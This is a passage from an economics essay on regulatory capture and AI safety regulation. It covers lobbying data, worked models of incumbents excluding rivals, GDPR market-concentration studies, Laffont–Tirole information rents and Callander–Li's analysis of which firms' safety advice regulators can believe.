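If a rule raises only marginal costs, and by the same percentage for every firm, no firm has a reason to lobby for it. Every firm raises its price by that percentage, and because buyers' total spending is assumed to stay the same, no firm's profit changes. If buyers could spend their money elsewhere, firms of every size would have reason to resist the rule.

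The two accounts can be reconciled, even though Salop and colleagues thought that marginal costs made a rule profitable. They also observed that a newcomer will enter only if it can cover its average cost, which includes fixed costs, so a fixed cost can raise the price by keeping firms out. Their rules could also raise one group's marginal costs more than another's, whereas Macedoni and Weinberger assume the same percentage increase for all.

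The model has a serious limitation for studying safety, because its rules never make a firm's product less harmful. They can only reduce how much firms sell or shift sales between firms. A rule that raises only fixed costs could increase total harm, because the surviving firms produce more. Macedoni and Weinberger avoid this result by assuming that productive firms do much less harm per unit. That would be a bold assumption for frontier AI, where the most capable models may also be the most dangerous.

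### What companies tell Congress

American law requires lobbyists to report what they lobbied about, but not which side they took. Macedoni and Weinberger started with almost 2.3 million reports from 1999 to 2020 and kept the 127,850 that covered relevant regulatory issues and came from companies with published accounts. They read 3,086 of these themselves and used their judgments to train two statistical classifiers, which sorted the rest. One classifier found a clear position in 34,289 reports.

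Larger companies were more likely to support stricter rules, whether Macedoni and Weinberger measured size by sales, employment or market share. The relationship was stronger in concentrated industries and in those that already had many regulations, as the model predicts. It was weaker for companies whose products closely resembled their competitors', perhaps because they would find it harder to recover the cost of the rule.

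However, in their preferred estimate, doubling a company's sales raised the probability of support by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A revised version, *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026), used large language models to classify over 20,000 reports and reached the same broad conclusion. Their summary of the research in ProMarket gives a much larger effect. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support a rule than one at the 25th with the same amount of capital. Comparing companies with equal capital should strengthen the effect of sales, because capital has the opposite effect, but such a large difference suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method.

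The 2024 classification may also be unreliable. It put 33,203 reports in the "support" category and only 1,086 in "oppose", so about 97% of the companies' clear positions favoured stricter rules. In the reports that the researchers read themselves, the figure was about 79%. The classifiers were right 81% and 86% of the time on average. If the better one was wrong about 14% of the full set, it misclassified roughly 18,000 reports, many times the number it labelled as opposed. According to the classification, ExxonMobil supported stricter rules every time it took a clear position. That may be accurate, but it seems at least as likely that the method mistook careful corporate language for support.

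Macedoni and Weinberger say they checked the later classifications against another sample read by hand and found no systematic bias. They also tested whether large companies support rules in order to shape them, advertise their quality or improve their reputation. None of these motives explained the link between size and support. This makes their theory more plausible, but companies may still be more willing to express support in writing than opposition.

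### Capital, debt and frontier developers

A company's assets and debts matter as well as its size. Macedoni and Weinberger found that companies with heavy debts or a lot of physical capital per worker tended to oppose stricter rules. A chemical company that has spent billions on specialised equipment, for example, may have to rebuild it when the rules change. Companies that could use their equipment for something else were less opposed. Companies with a larger share of intangible capital, such as software and know-how, were more likely to support stricter rules.

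Frontier developers have some characteristics that suggest they would support stricter rules and others that suggest they would oppose them. They are large companies in a concentrated industry, and much of their value lies in their models and expertise. The link between size and support was also clearest in the information and trade sectors. But developers depend on expensive computing hardware, and a company that has borrowed to build a data centre, or signed a long contract to rent one, has to keep paying even if a regulator delays its next model.

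Which consideration matters more probably depends on the type of rule. Chips can usually run a different model, so a developer can adapt its hardware to a new testing requirement fairly easily. A trained model is harder to adapt, and a developer would lose much of its original investment if a rule required it to retrain the model from scratch. We should therefore expect leading developers to be more open to audits and pre-release tests than to limits on training or long pauses. A developer that has borrowed heavily and needs revenue soon might still oppose a test that took several months.

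Past investment can also lead a company to support stricter rules. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2026) estimates that American listed companies spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it. The opponents have more carbon-intensive businesses, and the supporters do more green innovation. Similarly, an AI developer that has already built a testing laboratory would pay less to meet a testing rule than a rival without one.

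The AI industry has mostly been asking for lighter regulation. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 168% between 2022 and 2025. The industry was pressing Congress to override state laws and regulate lightly. This does not refute Macedoni and Weinberger's theory, because the count covers far more companies than the frontier developers, and the theory predicts that smaller firms will resist fixed costs.

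### When excluding a rival helps

An example shows how a company's interest can differ from society's. Two AI companies sell the same service at a price of P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity they sell. One of them, the incumbent, has a cost of 20 per unit. Each company chooses its quantity taking the other's as given (Cournot competition).

If the rival's unit cost is 40, the incumbent's best quantity is q₁ = (80 − q₂)/2 and the rival's is q₂ = (60 − q₁)/2. Solving the two equations gives about 33.3 units for the incumbent and 13.3 for the rival. If a rule instead excludes the rival, the incumbent sells 40 units at a price of 60. Total surplus in the table is consumer surplus plus profits, assuming for now that the service harms nobody.

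| | Both sell, rival's cost is 40 | Both sell, rival's cost is 30 | Incumbent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 53.3 | 50 | 60 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,089 | 1,250 | 800 |
| Incumbent's profit | 1,111 | 900 | 1,600 |
| Rival's profit | 178 | 400 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 2,378 | 2,550 | 2,400 |

When the rival's cost is 40, excluding it raises total surplus by 22. The incumbent makes the service at half the rival's cost, so the industry's production costs fall by 400. Consumers buy fewer units, but the ones they give up were worth only 378 to them. Consumers still lose 289 because the price rises, and the incumbent gets all of the benefit.

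When the rival's unit cost is 30, excluding it reduces total surplus by 150, but the incumbent gains 700, compared with 489 when the rival was less efficient. In this market, exclusion raises total surplus only if the rival's unit cost is above about 38. Below that, the more efficient the rival is, the more the incumbent gains by excluding it and the more society loses.

Political competition between the two companies would not prevent this. The efficient rival would lose its whole profit of 400, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to stay in the market, but the incumbent could spend up to 700 to remove it. Consumers would lose 450, but if they cannot organise, their loss does not affect the result.

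### When the rule also makes AI safer

Now suppose each unit causes an expected harm of 10 to people outside the market, and the rival's cost is again 40. A safety rule would cost each company a fixed 200. The rival earns only 178, so it would leave the market.

| | No rule | Rule cuts harm to 4 a unit | Rule does not cut harm per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | 1,089 | 800 | 800 |
| Profits after compliance | 1,289 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
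| Expected harm | 467 | 160 | 400 |
| Welfare | 1,911 | 2,040 | 1,800 |

If the rule works, welfare rises by 129. If it doesn't make the service any safer, welfare falls by 111, even though the incumbent sells less than the two companies did together. The rule has to reduce harm from 10 to about 7.2 a unit to keep welfare from falling.

The incumbent's profit rises from 1,111 to 1,400 whether or not the rule works, so we can't infer from its support whether the rule improves safety.

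The incumbent's opposition can be an equally poor guide to whether a rule benefits society. Suppose the rival's cost is 30 and a test costing each company 100 would cut harm from 10 to 4 a unit. The rival could afford the test and would stay in the market. Welfare would rise by 100, but the incumbent would lose 100 and should oppose the test. A needlessly elaborate version costing 410 would drive out the rival, which earns only 400. This version would have the same safety benefit, but it would reduce welfare by 220 and raise the incumbent's profit by 290. The incumbent would then have a financial reason to ask for more paperwork than safety requires, and it could present the request as extra caution.

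A regulator might protect itself against this by giving less weight to profits. *Consumer Surplus vs. Welfare Standard in a Political Economy Model* (Neven and Röller, 2000) modelled a competition authority that companies lobby when they want to merge. If the authority had to maximise total welfare, lobbying led it to approve some mergers that reduced welfare. If it considered only consumers, it blocked some that would have raised welfare. Either mistake could be worse, but the consumer standard did better when mergers were large and the authority's dealings were not very transparent.

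In the example with the rival at 40, a regulator could count only consumer surplus minus harm. That measure is 622 without the rule, 640 if the rule works and 400 if it doesn't, so the regulator would accept the useful rule and reject the useless one. It would also reject simple exclusion in the market without harm. That would give up the gain of 22, which may be reasonable if it makes the regulator harder to mislead. But the regulator would still need to know whether the rule cuts harm to 4 a unit, and it would depend on the incumbent for that information if the incumbent ran the tests.

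### Innovation and later entry

The example covers a single period, so it omits some of the most important effects of competition. Macedoni and Weinberger acknowledge that their model also omits effects on innovation and research. A rival with a unit cost of 40 may be inefficient only because it is new. If its cost would fall to 30 after three years, then, ignoring harm and compliance costs, excluding it would raise total surplus by 22 a year for those three years, or 67 altogether. From the fourth year, society would lose 150 a year, which would outweigh the earlier gain within six months.

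Excluding a rival may also give the incumbent less reason to cut its own costs or try a new kind of safeguard. The rival might even have developed the safer system. A calculation that holds costs and harm fixed leaves out these effects.

Other omissions make the rule look worse than it is. A high price attracts newcomers, and a fixed cost of 200 does not deter all of them. In this market, a rival with a unit cost below about 39 could pay the 200 and still make a profit. A less efficient rival could stay too, if investors expected it to improve enough to justify covering its early losses. With a unit cost of 40 it would lose about 22 a year under the rule, but with a unit cost of 30 it would earn 200. The rule would do more damage if investors could not judge the newcomer's prospects, or if the cost of compliance kept rising.

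### Concentration after GDPR

More heavily regulated industries tend to become more concentrated. Macedoni and Weinberger report in ProMarket that when regulation in an industry increased, more businesses closed, and small firms accounted for the entire increase. They accept that this pattern does not prove regulation caused the closures. For example, an industry might attract regulators because a few firms are already taking it over.

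The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has limited how companies collect and use personal data since 25 May 2018, provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. One week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU.

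They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration rose by 17% on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market split evenly between two companies scores 5,000, and one split 70% to 30% scores 5,800. Most of the increase came from suppliers that use personal data, among which Google and Facebook gained relative share.

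*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in a larger sample. It tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before GDPR took effect until six months after. Websites reduced their connections with outside suppliers, even websites the law did not cover. Google also lost business, but less than its competitors, so its share rose in markets such as advertising and analytics.

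These results fit the claim that a rule can strengthen the largest companies, though not quite by the mechanism in Macedoni and Weinberger's model. Customers stopped using the suppliers that closed, perhaps because a well-known supplier seemed legally safer. Those suppliers could not necessarily be said to have closed because they couldn't afford to comply. Something similar could happen in AI if hospitals and banks decided that only the biggest developers were safe to buy from, even if a smaller one had passed the same test.

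The overall effect was also short-lived. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that the number of suppliers and market concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels by the end of 2018. The change persisted only in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A study that stopped after a week would have greatly overstated the lasting damage to competition.

The effect on new products may have been more serious. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that consumer surplus from apps was about a third lower in the long run than it would have been without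 the law. That estimate depends on their model and excludes the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

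## What changes when the regulator cannot observe costs?

If a regulator knew what every safety test cost, it could require the cheapest one that worked, and no company could profit by proposing a more expensive one. Regulators rarely know these costs because they rely mostly on what the company shows them, while its managers have daily access to its accounts and engineering. The company can profit greatly from the regulator's ignorance, even if it has no rivals to exclude.

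The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built a theory of regulatory capture on this problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains that a regulator can often see what a firm spent, but not whether it tried hard to spend less or how cheaply it could have done the work.

Suppose a government buys something from a single supplier. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses whatever the supplier spends, so the supplier has no reason to economise. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier keeps every dollar it saves, so it will work hard to cut costs. But the price has to be high enough for an inefficient supplier to survive, and an efficient one keeps the difference between that price and its lower costs. Economists define a contract's incentive power as the share of its savings that the supplier keeps, which is zero under cost-plus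 and one under a fixed price.

Price caps give companies a strong incentive to cut costs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites research finding that telephone companies under price caps charged less on average, and reported higher profits, than those whose prices followed their costs. Efficient companies may have preferred price caps, so the caps may not explain the whole difference.

### What an efficient firm gains by hiding its costs

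Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, described a firm, an agency that investigates it, and a Congress that relies on the agency. They published the theory in a journal three years later. In the simplest case the firm produces one unit at a cost of

C = β − e.

Here β is what the unit would cost if the managers made no effort to economise, and e is their effort. An efficient firm's β is lower than an inefficient firm's by Δ, and the probability that the firm is efficient is ν. The managers' disutility from effort is ψ(e), which rises faster the harder they work.

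Congress sees C but not β or e, so it cannot tell whether a low cost comes from good technology or hard work. It reimburses C and pays the firm t on top. The firm's gain is therefore t − ψ(e), and it will refuse any contract that makes this gain negative. Congress wants to pay as little as possible, because each dollar of tax costs the public 1 + λ dollars. The extra λ is the harm that taxes do by discouraging work and trade.

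If Congress knew β, it would ask for effort up to the point where the effort to save one more dollar costs the managers a dollar, so that ψ′(e) = 1. It would then pay the firm exactly ψ(e), leaving it no surplus.

Now suppose Congress doesn't know β. It offers a contract meant for the inefficient firm, which must bring its cost down to a target and receives ψ(e) for the effort. The efficient firm can accept the same contract. Its costs start Δ lower, so it reaches the target with effort of only e − Δ. It collects ψ(e), bears ψ(e − Δ) and keeps

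Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δ).

An efficient firm earns an information rent, the extra profit it makes because the regulator doesn't know how low its costs are. Congress has to leave the firm at least this much, or the firm will pretend to be inefficient. An inefficient firm gets no rent, because it would have to work harder to imitate an efficient one.

The rent depends on how much effort Congress asks of the *inefficient* firm. The more it asks, the more it must pay, and the more the efficient firm saves by imitation. Congress therefore accepts some waste from the inefficient firm to reduce what it pays the efficient one. The best compromise is

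ψ′(e) = 1 − [λ/(1+λ)] × [ν/(1−ν)] × Φ′(e),

where Φ′(e) is the increase in the rent when the inefficient firm's effort rises slightly. The efficient firm still works as hard as it would if Congress knew everything, because weakening its own contract would not reduce the rent. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, unnecessarily high costs at a regulated firm are therefore not proof of bad regulation.

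### What the agency can hide

Congress relies on an agency because the agency has the time and expertise to investigate. With probability p the agency obtains hard evidence of β, and otherwise it learns nothing. If it obtains evidence, it can reveal it, or hide it by reporting that the investigation failed.

The firm has a reason to pay the agency to hide evidence only if it is efficient and the agency has discovered its costs. If Congress saw that evidence, the firm would lose its entire rent, Φ(e). An inefficient firm earns no rent whether or not Congress sees the evidence, and if the agency's search really did fail, there is no evidence to hide.

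Laffont and Tirole thought cash payments uncommon. A firm can instead offer an official a future job or a friendly relationship, hold back public criticism of the agency, or give money to the campaigns of politicians who influence it. These favours are inefficient, since a job offer may be worth less to the official than it costs the firm, and some carry legal risk. The firm therefore spends 1 + λ_f dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar.

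Let s₁ be the agency's income when it exposes an efficient firm, and s₀ its income when it reports nothing. The agency will report honestly if

(1 + λ_f)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e).

In other words, silence must cost the firm at least as much as it is worth. Congress can achieve this by paying the agency more for exposing an efficient firm, which uses tax money. It can also lower the incentive power of the inefficient firm's contract, which shrinks the rent and leaves less to bribe for, but wastes more effort. The cheapest policy combines the two:

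ψ′(e) = 1 − [λ/(1+λ)] × [ν/(1−ν)] × [1 + p/((1−p)(1+λ_f))] × Φ′(e).

The long bracket is the only change from the earlier formula. It reflects the cost of the agency's reward, which also rises with Φ.

No bribes occur under this policy. Laffont and Tirole compared visible attempts at capture to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules meant to prevent capture to the larger part underneath. An investigator might find no suspicious payments or job offers even though taxpayers were paying for weak incentives that Congress had chosen because it feared capture. Weak incentives alone are not evidence of capture, however, because Congress might also choose them to stop a firm from saving money by cutting quality that buyers can't judge in advance.

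### A worked example

In this example, one unit of money is $100 million and effort e costs e²/2. The efficient firm's β is 2 and the inefficient firm's is 2.5, so Δ is 0.5, and each type is equally likely. The agency learns the firm's type half the time. It receives 80 cents of each dollar the firm spends on a bribe, so 1/(1+λ_f) is 0.8. We set the cost of public funds, λ, to 0.3, which Armstrong and Sappington (2005) cite in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* as an approximate value for developed countries. They say it may be well above 1 in poorer ones.

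With these numbers the rent is Φ(e) = 0.5e − 0.125, so it rises by 0.5 for each unit of effort. If the agency is honest, the inefficient firm's effort when the agency finds nothing is

e = 1 − (0.3/1.3) × 1 × 0.5 = 0.885.

If the firm can bribe the agency, the long bracket becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and

e = 1 − (0.3/1.3) × 1 × 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.792.

Laffont and Tirole's general formula gives these results when output is fixed at one unit. A firm that kept 79 cents of each dollar it saved would choose the same effort of 0.79, so the figures also measure incentive power.

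| In millions of dollars, except effort | Congress knows β | β hidden, honest agency | β hidden, agency open to bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient firm's effort | 1 | 0.885 | 0.792 |
| Inefficient firm's production cost | 150 | 161.5 | 170.8 |
| Efficient firm's rent if the agency finds nothing | 0 | 31.7 | 27.1 |
| Agency's reward for exposing an efficient firm | 0 | 0 | 21.7 |
| Expected welfare loss | 0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

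Most of the saving comes from the reward. If Congress paid it and left effort at 0.885, the expected loss would be $4.5 million, and weakening the contract as well would reduce that by only about $0.1 million. If Congress instead let the firm buy the agency's silence and designed its contracts with that in mind, it would lose at least $4.8 million. Armstrong and Sappington show more generally that preventing bribes is worthwhile whenever the agency's income counts for at least as much in welfare as the firm's profit.

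The efficient firm is also worse off, because Congress expects it to try to bribe the agency and its rent falls from $31.7 million to $27.1 million as a result. A firm in this position should welcome laws that make bribery harder. If such laws cut the share of a bribe that reaches the agency from 0.8 to 0.2, effort would recover to 0.862 and the reward would fall to about $6 million.

But all this depends on Congress being able to pay the agency for its discoveries, and few civil servants receive such bonuses. Without a reward, the agency is honest only if the rent is zero, which requires a cost-plus contract under which the inefficient firm makes no effort. In the example, preventing bribery this way would cost $16 million, while tolerating it would cost at most about $6 million, so Congress would do better to accept capture.

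### Why some groups have more power than others

Laffont and Tirole (1991) listed four results in the published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. Two of them appear in the example: governments respond to the danger of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake, and the threat that an agency will protect producers leads to contracts with weak incentives.

Suppose a firm serves two groups of customers, one cheaper to serve than the other, and Congress doesn't know which is which. The more expensive group could pay the firm to report it as the cheaper one and so get a lower price. If the difference in cost is small, Congress does best to set the same price for both groups, which removes the reason to lie. If the difference is large, the firm would lose so much by lying that Congress can ignore the risk.

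The fourth result, which matters most for judging lobbying, is that a group has more power when it benefits from *inefficient* regulation. Laffont and Tirole call regulation inefficient when Congress knows less about the industry than the industry does. An agency's power lies in hiding evidence, so it can help only groups that want evidence hidden.

Their 1988 paper illustrates this with environmentalists and a factory that pollutes more when it produces more. If Congress has no evidence about the factory's costs, it asks an inefficient firm for less effort to cut them, which raises the price and lowers output. Environmentalists would therefore pay the agency to hide evidence that the firm is inefficient, while an efficient firm would pay it to hide evidence that it is efficient. The two groups' pressures on the agency add up, and Laffont and Tirole called them "objective accomplices". To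 give environmentalists less reason to bribe the agency, Congress raises output when it lacks evidence. This makes cost-cutting more valuable, so Congress asks the inefficient firm for more effort, which increases the efficient firm's rent. Strong environmentalists can make the polluter richer, as long as Congress needs to keep it open.

Now suppose the factory has a fixed output and can install equipment to reduce pollution. The same environmentalists want as much of this equipment as possible, and Congress will order more if it knows the cost is low. Hiding evidence of a low cost would hurt them, so they have no reason to pay the agency to do it and no power in the model. Consumers who want low prices are in the same position. The agency could threaten to hide evidence unless consumers paid it, but the threat would not be credible, because the agency earns its reward by telling the truth.

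A group has power, in the narrow sense used here, if the possibility of its organising changes the rules. Laffont and Tirole acknowledged that consumers might also act as watchdogs by finding information themselves, in which case better organisation could raise welfare.

### The contrast with Stigler

In Stigler's theory, voters' ignorance matters, but officials' knowledge of a firm's costs plays no role. An industry with enough political power could get a favourable rule even from officials who understood its costs perfectly.

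In Laffont and Tirole's theory, such an industry would have nothing to gain, because a Congress that knew β would pay the firm exactly what its effort cost. *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets* reaches the same conclusion for two monopolists that sell substitutes. If regulators have full information, the firms earn no rent and have no reason to lobby. Stigler took the amount at stake as given, but in these models it depends on how much the regulator knows.

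Becker expected competition between opposing groups to limit waste. In the other theory, the polluter and the environmentalists both benefit when Congress is ignorant, so neither has a reason to inform it, and waste grows.

Laffont and Tirole assumed that Congress tries to maximise welfare. They conceded that this is "clearly an oversimplification" because interest groups influence legislators too, but defended it as a first step that let them concentrate on the agency. Stigler's theory is more useful if legislators are also captured, since they would have little reason to reward an agency for exposing their supporters. Giving officials better information about costs should reduce capture if Laffont and Tirole are right, but may change very little if Stigler is.

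### Safety costs in AI

A developer that can reach a given level of safety cheaply gains if the regulator thinks doing so is expensive. Suppose a test would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. It would cost the developer either $20 million or $90 million, and the regulator considers the two equally likely. With no further evidence, it expects the test to cost $55 million and does not require it.

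If the true cost is $20 million, the developer saves that amount by keeping the regulator ignorant, and society loses a net benefit of $30 million. If the true cost is $90 million, the developer will willingly open its accounts. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, it is the efficient firm that gains from hiding its costs. Campaigners for safer AI resemble the environmentalists who want more pollution equipment. Both want the evidence to come out, so an official who can only hide it has nothing to offer them, however much they care.

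The outcome depends heavily on what the regulator assumes when it has no evidence. If the higher cost were $70 million, the regulator would expect an average cost of $45 million and require the test. A developer with low costs would gain nothing from secrecy, and one with high costs would have to prove them to win an exemption.

AI developers differ from Laffont and Tirole's firm in several ways. In the model, Congress reimburses the firm, whereas AI developers pay for their own safety work and sell to customers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that regulators of such firms rarely have the legal power to tax or subsidise them. An AI developer therefore usually gains its information rent by avoiding an obligation rather than by receiving a payment. It already keeps every dollar it saves on compliance, and the regulator can't weaken its incentive to cut these costs by reimbursing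 part of them.

The closest substitute is a rule that depends less on what officials believe about costs. If the regulator never required the test, or always did, evidence about its cost would not affect the decision, and nobody would pay to hide it. But in the example with costs of $20 million and $90 million, a regulator that always learned the true cost would require the test only when it cost $20 million, which would raise welfare by an average of $15 million a year. Never requiring the test gives up that gain, and always requiring it leaves society $5 million a year worse off than never requiring it.

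Laffont and Tirole thought of the agency's chance of finding evidence as depending on its budget. But an AI developer can often prevent an unwelcome discovery by refusing a government institute access, and then has no need to bribe anybody. In their model, Congress also sees the firm's total cost and receives the product it ordered, whereas an AI regulator may see neither what a developer spent on safety nor whether the system is safe.

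### Rivals and future rules

The firm in Laffont and Tirole's model has no competitors. Competition can help a regulator, because one firm's costs are a clue to another's. If Anthropic showed that a test cost $20 million, OpenAI would find it hard to claim that the same test cost $90 million. Armstrong and Sappington explain that even an imprecise clue can eliminate the information rent if the regulator can impose unlimited penalties and the firm doesn't mind risk. Real penalties have limits, so the firm would probably keep some of the rent. The clue would also be less useful if the developers agreed on a high estimate.

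Competition can also make a developer want the regulator to believe that compliance is cheap rather than expensive. Suppose the test costs one developer $20 million and its rival $90 million, and that requiring it would drive the rival out and bring the first developer another $60 million in profit before the cost of the test. The first developer would gain $40 million from the rule, so it has good reason to tell officials how cheap the test is. It might still hide other information, such as evidence that a simpler test would work equally well. The regulator therefore can't judge a developer's honesty from its cost claims alone, since a developer may call safety affordable to raise its rivals' costs or ruinous to protect an information rent.

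Regulators also revise standards over time. A developer that meets this year's standard for $20 million has shown officials that it could probably meet a stricter one next year. This gives the firm a reason to conceal its efficiency even if nobody reimburses its costs. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The firm may also decide not to invest in cheaper methods at all, because it expects the regulator to take away the savings.

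Levine, Rickman and Trillas (2006), in *Price Regulation and the Commitment Problem*, argue that a limited amount of capture can reduce both problems. They modelled a regulator that sets prices, as British utility regulators do, but cannot pay the firm or commit to future prices. The firm lobbies by offering the regulator a share of its information rent. This makes the regulator more willing to leave the firm some profit later, so the firm has more reason to invest now. In their simulations, capture could raise welfare significantly, but too much of it led to excessive prices.

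By the same reasoning, a developer might invest more in developing cheaper safeguards if it trusted a sympathetic regulator not to respond with ever stricter demands. But this benefit arises only because the regulator can't make binding promises. When Levine and colleagues assumed it could, the firm invested the ideal amount without any lobbying. An AI regulator could try to get the same result by promising to keep a standard fixed for five years, but this would be a serious risk if new models became dangerous in ways the standard did not cover.

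## What changes when the regulator cannot check safety claims?

Even a regulator that knew what every safeguard cost would need to know whether the safeguards worked. If developers can prove how safe their systems are, most will have good reason to do so. If they can't, the regulator has to decide whom to believe, and everyone who knows enough to advise it may benefit from its decision.

### When silence gives a firm away

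Suppose a test measures the percentage of dangerous requests a model refuses. The score is hard information, so a developer can hide it but can't forge it. Scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and every developer wants the regulator to think its score is high.

If the regulator assumed that a silent developer had an average score of 50, every developer above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. The average would keep falling until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. The regulator learns almost every score without requiring anyone to publish, because it can assume that a silent developer has the lowest score.

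This argument assumes the regulator knows that each developer has a result. Suppose instead that only half of them have run the test, and that the others can't prove they haven't. A silent developer may be hiding a bad score, or it may have nothing to hide. A developer with score x will be indifferent between publishing and staying silent if x equals the average for all the silent developers:

x = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (x/100) × (x/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (x/100)].

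The cutoff is about 41. Developers that score lower can stay silent, because the regulator can't tell them apart from those that never ran the test. Even if 90% of developers had run it, those scoring below 24 would stay silent. A law requiring developers to publish their results would help, but it would also have to require the test, because a developer that feared a bad score could otherwise avoid running it.

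Many safety claims are also impossible to prove. A developer can show that its model refused 300 dangerous requests in a row. Even if those requests were typical, the true failure rate could be close to 1%. And the developer can't prove that nobody will ever find a way around its safeguards.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know whether its system is safe either, so it may honestly report that it has found no danger and still be wrong. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that we can learn only a limited amount about a new technology in the laboratory, and that we learn most about its effect on society by using it.

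If nobody can check the scores, a developer with a score of 0 can make the same claim as one with a score of 100. Unravelling never starts, so the regulator has to treat every developer as average. Economists call such claims cheap talk, because a developer gives up nothing by making them and nobody can verify them. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. Passengers believe a pilot who says the weather is too dangerous for flying, because the pilot would be on the plane too.

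### Whose advice should a regulator believe?

In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) examine which firms a regulator can believe when it has only cheap talk to rely on, with AI as one of their main examples.

In their model, an incumbent sells an existing product and entrants sell nothing yet. Each firm has developed its own version of a new technology. If the regulator approves the technology, the firm with the best version takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to that version's quality. If the regulator refuses, the incumbent keeps the market with its old product.

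Every firm knows how good every version is, while the regulator knows only how likely each level of quality is. The regulator wants high quality and doesn't care who supplies it, but it suffers an extra penalty if the winning version is bad enough to cause harm. Each firm recommends the decision that would earn it the most, or says nothing if the decision makes no difference to it.

An entrant earns nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so it recommends approval whenever its version would win the market, even if that version is dangerous or worse than the old product. The regulator can learn from this advice who would win, but not whether the public would benefit.

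Because the incumbent already has a profit to lose, it recommends approval only if it would win the market with something better than its old product. The regulator can therefore trust a recommendation to approve. A recommendation to refuse is harder to interpret, because the new technology may be worse, or a rival's version may be so good that it would drive the incumbent out.

An incumbent with no rivals has the same interest as the regulator. Each additional competitor makes it more likely that another firm has the best version, so the incumbent recommends approval less often. Suppose each version has a 50% chance of being better than the old product, and the regulator refuses unless the incumbent recommends approval. With n firms, the probability of approval is (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

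| Number of firms | Chance that at least one version beats the old product | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

With ten firms, a better product almost certainly exists, but the regulator approves the technology only one time in ten. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that newcomers have more reason to innovate than an incumbent because they have no existing profit to lose. In this model, having no profit to lose is also why the regulator can't believe the newcomers' safety claims.

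Competition has this effect only up to a point. With enough firms, the regulator will conclude that the best version is probably good and approve the technology by default, unless it is extremely afraid of harm. If no entrant then recommends approval, the regulator can infer that the incumbent has the best version, and if the incumbent still prefers its old product, that the new technology is worse. But if five firms compete and all their versions are worse than the old product, the incumbent's version will be the best of them only one time in five. The other four times, an entrant recommends approval and the regulator lets a worse product onto the market.

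In the model, harm becomes less likely as the number of firms grows, because each firm is another independent chance of a good product. This may not be true of AI. If ten developers train their models in similar ways, all ten models may share the same dangerous flaw. Callander and Li acknowledge that this kind of shared uncertainty could leave a risk of harm even with intense competition.

### Protection that only looks like capture

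If there are too few firms for approval by default, the regulator in the model does better to give the incumbent a monopoly, because it then gets honest advice. An outsider would probably call this capture, although the regulator would be acting in the public interest.

Callander and Li use the model to explain the slow arrival of FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, the dominant American broadcaster, told the Federal Communications Commission that FM signals would interfere with AM radio and early television. The commission could not test these claims, and it restricted FM so heavily that listeners waited well over a decade for better sound. RCA was able to profit from FM when it arrived. The commission may have listened to RCA for the reasons in the model. Stigler would have attributed this to RCA's political power, and that explanation fits equally well.

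The model also assumes that firms stay silent when they have nothing to gain. If three or more firms advised the regulator and all but one told the truth, the regulator could identify the liar by comparing their advice. Callander and Li reject this possibility because some firms would have to lobby purely for a rival's benefit. Their assumption is reasonable for most companies, but less so for those whose employees or founders care about safety for its own sake and are willing to speak about it.

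### How to get more out of the incumbent

Callander and Li suggest three ways to improve the regulator's information.

The regulator could offer the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology. The incumbent might then recommend approval even if it knew that a rival would eventually replace it. It will do so if

π_new × (1 − δ^τ) > π_old,

where π_old is its yearly profit from the old product, π_new is its yearly profit from the new one during the monopoly, τ is the length of the monopoly in years, and δ is the value today of a dollar received next year. If the profits are $100 million and $150 million and δ is 0.9, the monopoly has to last 11 years. If the new technology would earn $300 million, four years is enough. The regulator doesn't know these profits, so it would have to guess. Callander and Li compare the arrangement to a patent, except that it rewards a firm that would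 otherwise block an innovation. Eleven years would be a very high price for honest advice in AI, where a leading model can be out of date within months.

The regulator could also let entrants compete with the incumbent's existing product before deciding whether to approve the new technology. Whoever wins that market will have a profit to protect, so the regulator can believe its recommendation to approve. An AI start-up might gain credibility by first succeeding with models that are already legal. This works best if firms that are good at the old product are usually good at the new one too. Otherwise the winner will often fear being displaced and advise the regulator to refuse.

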